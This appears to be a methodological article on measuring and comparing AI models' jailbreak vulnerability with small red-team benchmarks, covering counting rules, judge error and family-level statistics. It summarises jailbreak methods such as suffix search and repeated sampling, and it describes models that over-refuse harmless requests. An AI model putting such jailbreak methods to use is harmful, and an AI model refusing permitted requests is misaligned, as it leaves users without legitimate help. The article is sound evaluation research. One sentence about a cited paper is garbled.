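# Comparing the vulnerability of AI models with small red-team benchmarks

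## What a score from a hundred attack scripts estimates

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. With AI language models, it mostly means writing prompts meant to elicit something the developer trained the model to refuse, such as help with a weapon. A prompt that works is called a jailbreak. A red-team benchmark is a fixed collection of such attacks. Evaluators run the collection against several models and publish each model's attack success rate, the share of attacks that worked. Readers tend to treat these rates as a safety ranking.

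Many of these collections contain only about a hundred attacks, and many of the attacks are variations on a few ideas. What the rates estimate determines whether a gap between two of them is evidence about the models or only describes the results on those particular attacks.

### The parts of a benchmark

A small red-team benchmark starts from attack goals, which are plain requests for things an attacker might want from the model. An attack script is a fixed prompt, or a fixed sequence of messages, that combines a goal with a technique for getting past the model's refusal. Evaluators replay each script unchanged against every model. Scripts that share an idea, a template or a scenario form an attack family, and they tend to succeed or fail together. A run is one replay of one script against one model. Repeated runs can end differently because a language model's output is usually partly random.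 A judge, which may be a person, a rule or another model, decides whether the response counts as a success. The attack success rate is the share of goals that the judge counts as met, under a stated rule for how many attempts each goal gets.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a current benchmark with all of these parts, built for the industry consortium MLCommons. Its goals are 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven kinds of harm. The team reworks these requests with twelve known jailbreak techniques (the published results cover eleven) and sends each resulting prompt as a single message to eight models with public weights. A group of language models acts as the judge, and the team checked its verdicts against human labels. The eight models also receive the requests in plain form as a baseline. Across all eight, the share of unsafe responses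 rose from 11.08% without the attacks to 18.65% with them.

Two prompts in this design can be related because they share a technique or because they share an underlying request. Maple and colleagues sort the techniques by mechanism into four broad families and seventeen narrow types. They also acknowledge that their prompts are repeated transformations of a fairly small set of requests, and give this as one reason they have not yet published each model's results for each type of harm.

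A script can contain several messages, and success can be judged from the state of a simulation instead of from text. For *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) recorded attack sessions of up to ten messages each against a team of AI agents that runs a simulated nuclear control room. They then replayed 149 recorded sessions unchanged against four models and counted a success whenever the simulated plant lost one of its six critical safety functions.

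### Two models and a hundred scripts

Suppose a benchmark has 100 scripts in 20 families of five. Each script has its own goal and gets one run against each of two models, A and B, so the share of scripts that succeed is also the share of goals met. The results are these:

| Families | Scripts | Successes against A | Successes against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 20 | 16 (four in each family) | 0 |
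| 5 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 and 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 4 (the same four) |
| 9 to 20 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 18 |

A scores 30% and B 18%. Only 20 scripts separate the models: 16 work against A alone and 4 against B alone. Another 14 work against both, and 66 against neither. The 20 scripts that separate the models all come from five families, of which four count against A and one against B. So someone who counts scripts sees a margin of 16 to 4, and someone who counts families sees 4 to 1. (How much uncertainty each way of counting leaves is a matter for later.)

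### Showing a weakness, describing a test, inferring beyond it

The least demanding use of such results is to show that a weakness exists. One real success is enough for this, and the rate hardly matters. A 1% success rate would show that model A has the weakness as well as 30% does. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this kind of red-teaming to an existence proof and exempt it from their criticism of success rates. As Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, failures and clean results are not equally strong evidence. A failure that evaluators can reproduce is strong evidence that the model is capable of it. If the failure is rare, a clean result is almost no evidence that the model is incapable of it, because a model that was capable of it would probably have had a clean result too.

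According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a key advantage of red teams over benchmarks is that they can adapt to each system and design inputs to bring out its worst behaviour. The report also notes that a team's make-up, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can all change what it finds. Because teams differ in these ways and adapt their attacks to each model, two teams' tallies are a poor basis for ranking two models, even if every weakness counted is genuine.

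A success rate can also simply describe the results of one test. Of these 100 scripts, 30 succeeded against A and 18 against B. That description is enough for a developer who wants to know whether an update fixed these particular weaknesses, but the total leaves out which scripts succeeded. Lee and colleagues' four models had similar totals, from 8.7% to 12.1%, but mostly different weaknesses. Of the 149 sessions, 50 defeated at least one model, and none defeated all four.

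Most readers of a leaderboard treat the scripts as a sample and want to know how the models would do on other attacks. For AI benchmarks in general, NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards institute, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the choice of questions in the benchmark depends partly on chance. In the institute's analysis of one science benchmark, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A model can therefore be better on the test even when the evidence that it is better at that kind of question is weak.

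### Estimand and estimate

Chouldechova and colleagues use a clinical trial to explain the step from description to inference. Suppose 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. These percentages indisputably describe the trial. A doctor who prescribes the new treatment, however, relies on a claim about other patients. For that claim, the survival rates in the whole patient population are the estimands, and the trial's percentages are estimates of them. Calling the new treatment superior is a further, evaluative claim, because it assumes that three-year survival is the right thing to care about and that side effects or cost do not outweigh it.

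For attacks, the counterpart of the patient population is what they call a probabilistic threat model. It has three components:

- a success criterion *s*, which settles whether a response to a given goal really is undesirable behaviour. It is an ideal standard, and the judge is the working substitute for it.
- a distribution of goals *D*, which fixes what attackers want and how often they want it.
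- conditions *C*, which cover what the attacker knows, may do and can spend, and how the attacks come about.

The estimand is then the attack success probability. Write *P* for a goal drawn from *D*, and *L*(*P*) for the response of model *L* when someone attacks it with that goal under the conditions *C*. In the simplest case, with one attempt per goal,

α = Pr[ *s*(*L*(*P*); *P*) = 1 ].

α is the chance that an attack with a randomly drawn goal truly succeeds. The rate a benchmark reports is an estimate of α. Kaur concludes that a harm rate is never a property of the model alone, because a different attack procedure, scoring rule, threat model or sampling method changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

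This definition specifies a distribution over goals and treats the attacks as part of the conditions. In a set of replayed scripts, the scripts vary too, so the definition must also specify how often each kind would occur. If an attack is a goal paired with a script, the natural estimand is the chance that an attack from a stated population succeeds against a model. In the example, the difference of 12 percentage points estimates the difference between A's chance and B's.

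The choice of population can matter more than anything else in the test. If the designers had written 20 scripts for family 5 instead of five, and four in five had still worked against B, then 30 of the 115 scripts would have worked against each model. Fifteen more variants of one idea would have eliminated the gap without any change in either model. The results don't show that five scripts per family was the right number.

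Few benchmarks define the population their attacks are drawn from. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI did so in *AI Security Leaderboard*, with a space of more than a hundred million valid combinations of known techniques. They drew 1,000 attacks from it at random, spread evenly over 23 core strategies, and had an experienced red-teamer assemble another 500 from the same techniques. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the goals in at least one of five domains. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the 1,000 random attacks (6%) and 385 of the 500 expert attacks (77%) met that standard. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 random attacks (2%) and 231 expert attacks (46%) did. Both sets were tested on the same models with the same goals and judge, so only the distribution of attacks differed. It is valuable to know exactly what the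 random sample estimates, but presumably few attackers choose their techniques at random.

Grok did worse than Gemini in both pools, but in Lee and colleagues' work the order of two models depends on whether the attacks are fresh or replayed. When the attacking program generated fresh attacks against each model, GPT-5.4-mini lost a safety function in 23.7% of sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5%. On the 149 replayed sessions, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly worse, with 11.4% against 8.7%. The replay set lacks one of the eight test conditions, the one where Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst relative to GPT-5.4-mini (43.1% against 1.4%). This explains only part of the reversal, because without that condition the fresh-attack rates are still about 27% for GPT-5.4-mini and 37% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rest may come from how the attacking program adjusted to each model, from how sessions were selected for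 replay, or from chance, since the replay results differ by only four sessions (17 against 13).

### The two requirements

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of success rates. **Conceptual coherence** means that the two estimands are worth comparing for the claim at hand. Two-year survival under one treatment against three-year survival under another would fail this, however many patients took part. A red-teaming counterpart is the statement that a model is "more vulnerable" on one kind of harm than on another, when the goals for one kind may be much easier to achieve. The statement would make sense if both sets of goals followed what users really ask. When two models face identical scripts, most of this comes for free, as long as the rules for counting attempts and successes are the same too; *Concerns in Benchmarking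 Jailbreaks* describes *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026)

 reports a case in which a change of evaluation procedure moved the same attack family from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

**Measurement validity** means that the reported rates measure the estimands. The judge's verdicts have to match the success criterion, and about equally well for both models. The benchmark's goals also have to fit the threat model. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from a published study, which had reported success rates above 80% in that category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Under OpenAI's usage policy, complying with one request would be a clear violation, seven requests were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. A high success rate on such requests is poor evidence of vulnerability.

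Without a written test specification, nobody can tell how much of the range of possible attacks a hundred scripts cover. *Application*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab that treats a red-team set as a measuring instrument, recommends writing one. The specification lists the categories of attack, the minimum number of scripts in each, the intended spread of difficulty and the scoring rule.

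### What one might claim from 30% against 18%

The same two numbers can stand behind very different sentences. The table runs roughly from the easiest to defend to the hardest.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Both models have weaknesses. | One confirmed success against each |
| On these scripts, in these runs, A fell more often than B. | Complete records, and a judge that is equally accurate on both models' responses |
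| A would fall more often if someone ran the same scripts again. | Repeated runs, with the same model versions and settings |
| A falls more often to attacks from these 20 families. | Scripts that represent each family fairly, and a reason for the weight each family gets |
| A falls more often to attacks of this general sort, including families outside the set. | A stated population of families, and a large enough sample that represents it |
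| A falls more often to the attacks people really attempt. | Evidence about real attacks, and a way to weight the scripts to match them |
| A is easier to break than B for any attacker. | Searches that adapt to each model, and an argument about what they could have missed |

More scripts from the same 20 families would help with the fourth claim but do little for the fifth, because its sample is the families, not the scripts. The sixth claim is hard to test because data is lacking. Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 ordinary user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But ordinary queries are not attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to compare the benchmarks with.

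"B is safer than A" does not fit neatly in the table because it is a value judgment that depends on what safety includes. A model that refuses every sensitive question would do very well on all 100 scripts. Three of the models Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. One possible explanation they offer is that these models react to the look of a jailbreak rather than to the harmful request inside it. To distinguish this from real robustness, evaluators would also have to send harmless requests and count the refusals.

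The claim about any attacker differs in kind from the others because a success rate is an average over attacks, and an attacker who can choose needs only one that works. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in either of their pools, but they caution that this does not guarantee security. Their test left out methods that adapt to the target. In the example, every script in families 6 and 7 worked against both models, so anyone who knows those two families can break B as easily as A, whatever the models' average success rates.

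## Making attack success rates comparable before testing them

The 12-point gap between models A and B in the example is evidence of a difference in vulnerability only if the same counting rule applied to both, the judge's verdicts were right, and the goals were ones a model should refuse. Otherwise, the scores can differ even when the models are equally vulnerable. A confidence interval doesn't account for these errors, because it only describes how much a rate might vary across samples drawn in the same way. A larger benchmark narrows the interval but doesn't remove an error common to every sample.

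### One attempt or many

An attack success rate is the share of goals met, and evaluators differ in how many attempts they allow per goal. The one-shot rate allows one attempt. The best-of-K rate counts a goal as met if at least one of K attempts succeeds.

Suppose a script succeeds against a model with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. One run fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all K fail with probability (1 − *p*)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

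1 − (1 − *p*)^K.

A script that succeeds on 1% of attempts (*p* = 0.01) has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts (K = 392), since 1 − (0.99)^392 ≈ 0.98.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues compared their own attack, which varies the settings a model uses to generate text, with GCG, which searches for a string of characters to append to the request. Against Llama 2 13B Chat, they reported success rates of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues examined how they had arrived at these rates. For their own attack, Huang and colleagues had drawn eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge. For GCG, they had judged a single response. Because the attacks had such different numbers of attempts, the two rates don't show which is stronger. A fairer test would have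 given GCG 392 attempts too, using the strings it tries during its search.

Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 responses under every setting. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is), while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. In another test, they sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success. The study those requests came from had reported 31% for one attempt without a jailbreak and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, though with a different judge. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these figures don't show how safe current models are, but counting the best of many attempts can still raise the measured success rate.

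Papers sometimes use the same name for different rules for calculating attack success rates. Some papers use "Top-1" for the share of goals that at least one of several prompt templates achieves. Others use it for the success rate of the single best template. If each of two templates works on a different half of the goals, the first definition gives 100% and the second 50%.

### Equal averages that diverge

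Best-of-K rates also depend on how much success rates vary between scripts, which a benchmark can't measure if it runs each script only once. For example, suppose two models both have a one-shot rate of 10%. Against the first, every script has a 10% chance of working on each attempt, while against the second, 10% of the scripts always work and the rest never do. After 20 attempts per script, the first model's rate is 88% and the second's is still 10%.

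Real models fall somewhere in between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of success probabilities with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here written *u* and *v*. Its mean, *u*/(*u* + *v*), is the one-shot rate. Averaging (1 − *p*)^K over the distribution gives

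best-of-K rate = 1 − [Γ(*u* + *v*) Γ(*v* + K)] / [Γ(*v*) Γ(*u* + *v* + K)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large K, the share of goals that still hold out shrinks in proportion to K^(−*u*). When *u* is small, many goals have success probabilities close to zero and the rate climbs slowly.

To test the method, called SABER, the researchers made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests for every combination of three attacks, two models and two judges. The results below are for the attack that randomly scrambles and re-capitalises the letters of the request, with the HarmBench classifier as the judge. The one-shot and best-of-100 rates were calculated from the fitted parameters, and the best-of-1,000 rates were measured.

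| | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted *u* and *v* | 0.37 and 2.14 | 0.81 and 14.31 |
| One-shot rate | 15% | 5% |
| Best-of-100 rate | 77% | 82% |
| Best-of-1,000 rate | 92.6% | 97.6% |

On one attempt, Llama looks almost three times as resistant as GPT-4.1-mini. The fitted curves cross at around 50 attempts, after which Llama is more vulnerable. With the other judge, the models are nearly equal at 1,000 attempts (88.6% and 88.0%), so the reversal may partly depend on the judge. But under both judges, Llama's large one-attempt advantage is gone by 1,000 attempts.

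These results have two limitations. First, each attempt scrambles the letters again, so the spread includes randomness from the attack as well as from the model. A replayed script stays fixed. Second, the Beta curve passed a test of fit in nine of the twelve combinations, including both columns of the table, but it fit less well where unusually many requests had success rates near 0 or 1.

Even so, SABER predicted the best-of-1,000 rate from 100 attempts per request with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. Putting each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − *p*)^K gave an average error of 12.04 points. This simpler method fails because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets *p* = 0, so its predicted success rate is zero for any number of attempts. If its true chance of success is 1 in 500 per attempt, it has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

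Going from many attempts to fewer is easier and needs no Beta curve. If a script succeeded in *c* of *n* runs, an unbiased estimate of its best-of-K rate, for K up to *n*, is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, K) / C(*n*, K),

where C(*n*, K) is the number of ways to choose K runs from *n*. The formula gives the share of those choices that include at least one success. For three successes in ten runs, the one-shot estimate is 0.30 and the best-of-5 estimate is 0.92. Evaluators who keep the outcome of every run can therefore put two models on the same rule afterwards. Those who record only that a script "worked at some point" can't.

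### Variation between runs and settings

Under the one-shot rule, a second run of the whole benchmark can give a slightly different rate. If script *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, the variance of the rate over *n* scripts due to randomness between runs alone is the sum of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) divided by *n*². For 100 scripts that each work 30% of the time, the standard deviation is 4.6 percentage points. If 30 scripts always work and 70 never do, the standard deviation is zero. Averaging over several runs per script divides this variance by the number of runs.

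Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose the most probable continuation, doesn't quite remove the variation. Chouldechova and colleagues got different outputs from settings that should have been deterministic, possibly because of the number format and the way their software split the model across processors. Most chatbots also don't run at temperature 0. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues for judging several responses generated under realistic conditions, because a model that looks robust at temperature 0 may still produce harmful text fairly often once people use it.

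Differences in set-up are a bigger problem than random variation because extra runs don't average them out. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama-3.1-8B in several configurations that a careful researcher might choose. The attack succeeded on 77% of goals with the message format that Meta recommends and on 85% with the format in a widely used software library. The success rate was 71% when the model's weights were compressed to 8 bits and 47% without the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). Some of these differences within one model are larger than a 12-point gap between two models.

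### What judge error does to a score

Let α be the true attack success probability, as before. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it flags. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of real failures that it flags by mistake. Real successes make up a share α of the responses and contribute TPR·α to the score. Real failures make up the other 1 − α and contribute FPR·(1 − α). So

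expected score = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally vulnerable and the judge is equally accurate on both, yet the models' scores differ by 14 points. The table shows the error rates that produce this difference.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
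| Share of verdicts that are correct | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected score | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge produces more false negatives than false positives on X, and the reverse on Y. With enough scripts, the difference between 0.46 and 0.60 would be statistically significant at any chosen level.

An imperfect judge can still support a valid comparison. If TPR and FPR are the same for both models, the expected gap between their scores is (TPR − FPR) times the true gap. The expected gap is smaller than the true one, but the models stay in the same order as long as the judge is more likely to flag a real success than a failure. The comparison becomes unreliable when the error rates differ between models, which an overall accuracy figure can hide, as it does for X and Y.

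False positives matter most when real successes are rare. With α = 0.02, a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, the expected score is 6.7%, of which 4.9 percentage points come from false positives. Best-of-K counting makes this much worse. A model that never complied would still have a best-of-392 rate of 98% if the judge had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each response.

### How far judges err in practice

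Judges' error rates differ between models. Beyer and colleagues applied two common judges to more than five million responses. The gap between the two judges' measurements of attack success varied by model and reached 24%, even though all four models in that comparison derive from Mistral 7B. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an older case in which the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave it 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

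*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) studied Garak, a free program that scans language models for weaknesses. The team kept the attacks and responses fixed and changed only the judge, replacing Garak's mostly rule-based judges with a language model. The two disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six. Judged against a second language model across those 22 categories, Garak's judges were right 72% of the time and the replacement 89%, though Garak's judges did better in four categories. This reference model was itself imperfect, agreeing with a human reader on 93% of 200 responses. The paper's headline figure is that reported rates can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. That is close to a worst case, because each margin equals the judge's rate of disagreement with the reference, as if every mistake went in the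 same direction.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn et al., 2026) compared the verdicts of four widely used judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four models under five attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. Accuracy also depended on the model under test. For plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of the time on those of a larger Gemma model.

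The near-chance figure describes performance on contested cases. People labelled only responses that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the obvious refusals that any judge gets right. The contested cases still determine the success rate, and an attack that makes thousands of attempts produces many of them. In one of the comparisons by Schwinn and colleagues, such an attack had the highest success rate before they corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

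Adding judges does not always reduce judging errors. Schwinn and colleagues found some kinds of request on which their judges almost all agreed and were consistently wrong. Erez and colleagues found that a majority vote of three models was right 88.1% of the time, compared with 89.3% for the best single model.

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same attack. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) had a judge evaluate each attack ten times and counted a success only if all ten verdicts were "harmful". Compared with a single verdict, this lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven of their configurations. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, the drop disappeared. For one attack, raising that temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the ten-verdict rate from 86% to 32%. The set held only ten prompts, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but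 the cause is clearly randomness in the judge's sampling. Setting the temperature to 0 makes verdicts repeatable, though they can still be wrong.

### Correcting the rate with human labels

If evaluators know TPR and FPR for a model, they can solve the equation for α:

α = (score − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For X this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.50, and for Y (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.50. The corrected rates are equal, so the original gap came from the judge's errors. Estimating the two error rates requires human labels, separately for each model, on both the responses that the judge flagged and those that it passed. Schwinn and colleagues had labels only for flagged responses, so they multiplied each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that were harmful. The product equals TPR·α, which excludes false alarms but also excludes the successes that the judge missed,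 so it is a lower bound on α.

Stanford AIMS Lab recommends a related method called prediction-powered inference, which combines many verdicts from an automated judge with a small set of human ones. In its simplest form, the method takes the judge's success rate on all responses and adds a correction, which is the human rate minus the judge's rate on a random sample that people have labelled. Suppose the judge flags 600 of 1,000 responses from model Y as successful attacks, and a person labels 100 others drawn in the same way. In that sample, the judge flags 60 responses but the person counts 50 successes, because the judge missed 5 and wrongly flagged 15. The correction is −0.10, so the estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.50.

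The correction makes the estimate less precise. If the responses are independent, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 5.0 from the 100 human labels alone. So a judge that is right 80% of the time adds very little here, even with 1,000 verdicts. A judge that is right 95% of the time would reduce the standard error to about 2.7 points.

For a benchmark of a hundred scripts with one run each, two models produce only 200 responses, so it is simpler for a person to read them all than to correct for the judge's errors. Correction becomes worthwhile with many models or many runs. If the judge flags few responses, it is then more efficient to label all of those and a random sample of the rest, weighting the sample to represent all the unflagged responses. Human readers make mistakes too, and they need a written criterion. Schwinn and colleagues,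 for example, counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. A criterion that required usable instructions would give lower rates.

### Goals that are not harmful, and models that refuse everything

A perfect judge and a common counting rule don't help if the goals are wrong. The ten doubtful requests about political activities, described earlier, belong to the same set of 160 that Chouldechova and colleagues sent to Llama 2. The original study reported one-shot success rates between 31% and 52% for the whole set without any jailbreak, and rates of 80% or more in some categories, such as adult content. The adult content category includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which no sensible reading of the providers' policies forbids. Several of the political requests only ask whether the model can do something, and Llama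 3 replied to three of them by asking for more details. The 83% success rate from plain resampling was also measured on this set, so it mixes real failures with harmless answers.

Bad goals raise every score and also penalise whichever model is more willing to answer harmless questions. In the example, 16 scripts succeeded against A alone. Suppose a reviewer finds that ten of those had harmless goals. Removing them leaves A with a rate of 20 out of 90 (22%) and B with 18 out of 90 (20%), which shrinks the gap from 12 points to 2.

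Developers also disagree about what a model should refuse. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. Beyer and colleagues suggest keeping only goals that most or all developers prohibit, so that no model is counted as vulnerable for behaviour its developer chose to allow. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves contested kinds of harm untested.

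Over-refusal distorts attack success rates in the opposite direction. A model that refuses harmless requests can have a low rate even if it cannot recognise an attack. Stanford AIMS Lab compares the problem to a medical test, which must detect disease and also clear healthy people.

Evaluators can measure over-refusal by pairing scripts with harmless requests that use the same technique or scenario. If B refused 70 of 100 such requests and A refused 5, B's lower success rate would probably reflect a general reluctance to answer. The harmless requests need to be clearly harmless. Of two examples that Beyer and colleagues contrast, asking how to pop a balloon by stabbing it is a fair test, but asking for an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs, is not. These tests take little effort, since one response per request is enough, but few papers on defences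 report them. Reporting the refusal rate alongside the attack success rate is better than combining them into one score, because how much over-refusal is acceptable depends on what the model is for.

### Checks before any significance test

Most of these are much easier to do before the results are in, and some are impossible afterwards.

- Write the counting rule as a formula, including the number of attempts and what happens when they disagree. Save the outcome of every run.
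- Use the same system prompt policy, temperature and response length for every model, and record the model version, message format and any compression of the weights. Where a setting has to differ between models, test whether it moves the rate.
- Have someone read every goal against a written policy before seeing any results. Dropping goals afterwards makes it too easy to drop the inconvenient ones.
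- Fix the judge's version and instructions, set its temperature to 0, and run it on all the models' responses.
- Give a human reader responses from each model, including ones that the judge passed, without saying which model wrote them. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses for any new attack or defence. Tabulate missed successes and false alarms separately for each model.
- Send the harmless counterparts and report the refusal rates.
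- Recompute the gap with the other counting rules and judges that seemed reasonable at the start. If A and B change places, publish both orders and the choice that separates them.

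## How much independent evidence the scripts hold

Suppose the scores of 30% for model A and 18% for model B have passed all of those checks. The 12-point gap could still be due to chance in which scripts the designers wrote. How likely that is depends on how much independent evidence the 100 scripts contain. They provide 100 pieces of evidence if results within a family are independent, but only 20, one per family, if scripts in the same family always succeed or fail together.

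### Resampling single scripts

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary from one sample to the next by drawing new samples from the results in hand. The naive bootstrap draws single scripts, as if each were independent evidence. Its simplest form also ignores the fact that both models faced the same scripts:

1. From A's 100 results, draw 100 at random with replacement. Some scripts come up several times, and about 37 don't come up at all.
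2. Do the same for B, with a separate draw.
3. Subtract B's success rate in its draw from A's.
4. Repeat 10,000 times.

The standard deviation of the 10,000 differences is the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance. The middle 95% of the differences form a percentile interval. In the example, the standard error is 6.0 percentage points and the interval runs from about 0 to 24.

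For a simple average, a formula gives the same standard error without any resampling:

√(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.18 × 0.82/100) = 0.060.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore considers the bootstrap unnecessary for most large evaluations. Both methods assume that the questions in a test are a random sample from a much larger, unseen population.

### Pairing the models' results

Separate draws waste information. If A's draw happens to contain many easy scripts and B's doesn't, the difference between them partly reflects the scripts. The remedy is to draw the 100 scripts once and use both models' results on each. Only the 20 scripts that separate the models then contribute to the difference: 16 count +1, 4 count −1, and the other 80 count 0. The standard error becomes

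√[(0.20 − 0.12²)/100] = 0.043,

or 4.3 points, and the interval runs from about 4 to 20.

Miller shows that pairing reduces the variance of the difference between two models' average scores by twice the covariance of their per-question scores, divided by the number of questions. The covariance is positive whenever the models tend to score high on the same questions. Here, A's and B's results have a correlation of 0.49, so pairing cuts the variance almost in half without requiring more questions.

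The exact version of McNemar's test uses only the 20 scripts on which the models differ. It is one of several paired tests in the free software library that Chandrahas (2026) describes in *evalci*. If the models were equally vulnerable and the scripts independent, each of the 20 would be as likely to count against A as against B. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4, in either direction, would then be 0.012. By the usual 5% standard, A is significantly more vulnerable than B.

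### Resampling whole families

The family bootstrap works the same way, except that it draws 20 families with replacement instead of 100 scripts. Each drawn family includes all five of its scripts and both models' results on them. If family 1 is drawn twice, its four successes against A count twice. If family 5 isn't drawn, that resample contains no script that works against B alone.

The standard error is now about 8.5 points, and the percentile interval runs from −4 to 28. In about 12% of resamples, the gap disappears or reverses.

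The calculation also works by hand. Four families have a difference of +80 points, one has −80 and fifteen have 0, so the average is 12 points. The ordinary formula for the standard error of an average of 20 numbers gives 8.8 points, slightly more than the bootstrap for a reason explained below. With 20 families there are 19 degrees of freedom, so the multiplier from the *t* distribution is 2.09 instead of the usual 1.96. The interval is 12 ± 18, or −6 to 30. A sign test on the families, which works like the exact test on scripts, compares the four positive differences with the one negative difference and gives p = 0.375.

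| Unit of evidence | Paired? | Standard error (points) | 95% interval | Exact test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | No | 6.0 | 0 to 24 | |
| Script | Yes | 4.3 | 4 to 20 | 16 against 4, p = 0.012 |
| Family | No | 12.6 | −14 to 38 | |
| Family | Yes | 8.8 | −6 to 30 | 4 against 1, p = 0.375 |

Pairing helps with families too, so evaluators should do both.

### Why the conclusion changes

The five scripts in family 1 share an idea, and four of them worked against A, presumably because A is weak against that idea. After the first success, the other three added little independent evidence, but the exact test on scripts counted all four as independent results. A new benchmark of the same kind would contain different families, and two more families like family 5 would remove most of the gap.

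The results by family fit a gap of 25 points as well as they fit a gap of 0, so the wide interval is not evidence that the models are equal. The sign test could not have reached the 5% standard with only five informative families, because even if all five had counted against A, it would have given p = 0.0625.

Whether to resample families depends on the claim. If the claim is only about which model fails more often against these 20 families, and each family's five scripts are a fair sample of its possible variants, then the families stay fixed and only the scripts within each family vary. In most families all five scripts gave the same result, so little variation remains and the standard error is only about 2 points. That is probably too low, because five identical results don't prove that a sixth would match, but the gap is well supported for this narrow claim. For a claim about attacks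 of this general sort, including families outside the set, the right standard error is 8.8 points. The naive paired figure of 4.3 points is too small for this broader claim, though it is too large for the narrow one.

### Intraclass correlation and effective sample size

The intraclass correlation, written ρ, measures how alike results are within a family. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between families. At ρ = 0, the results of two scripts from the same family are no more alike than those of two scripts from different families. At ρ = 1, every script in a family gives the same result.

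Take a family of *m* scripts whose results each have variance σ². The variance of their average contains *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Adding these and dividing by *m*² gives

(σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Independent scripts would give σ²/*m*. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and it shows how much the grouping inflates the variance. The effective sample size is the number of independent scripts that would give the same precision:

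*n*ₑ = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

For the paired differences in the example, ρ is about 0.74. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.74, or about 4, so the 100 scripts provide about as much evidence as 25 independent ones. Adding more variants to the same families hardly helps: with 20 scripts in each family, the benchmark would have 400 scripts but an effective sample size of only about 27. Adding 20 new families of five scripts instead would bring the total to 200 scripts and the effective sample size to about 50.

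A small correlation also matters when the families are large. In Kaur's example, with 25 scripts per family and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is less than a third of the apparent one. Kaur also warns against entering the effective sample size into an exact interval for a proportion, because such intervals assume a whole number of independent trials and the effective size can be a fraction, such as 25.2. A model that includes the correlation directly is sounder.

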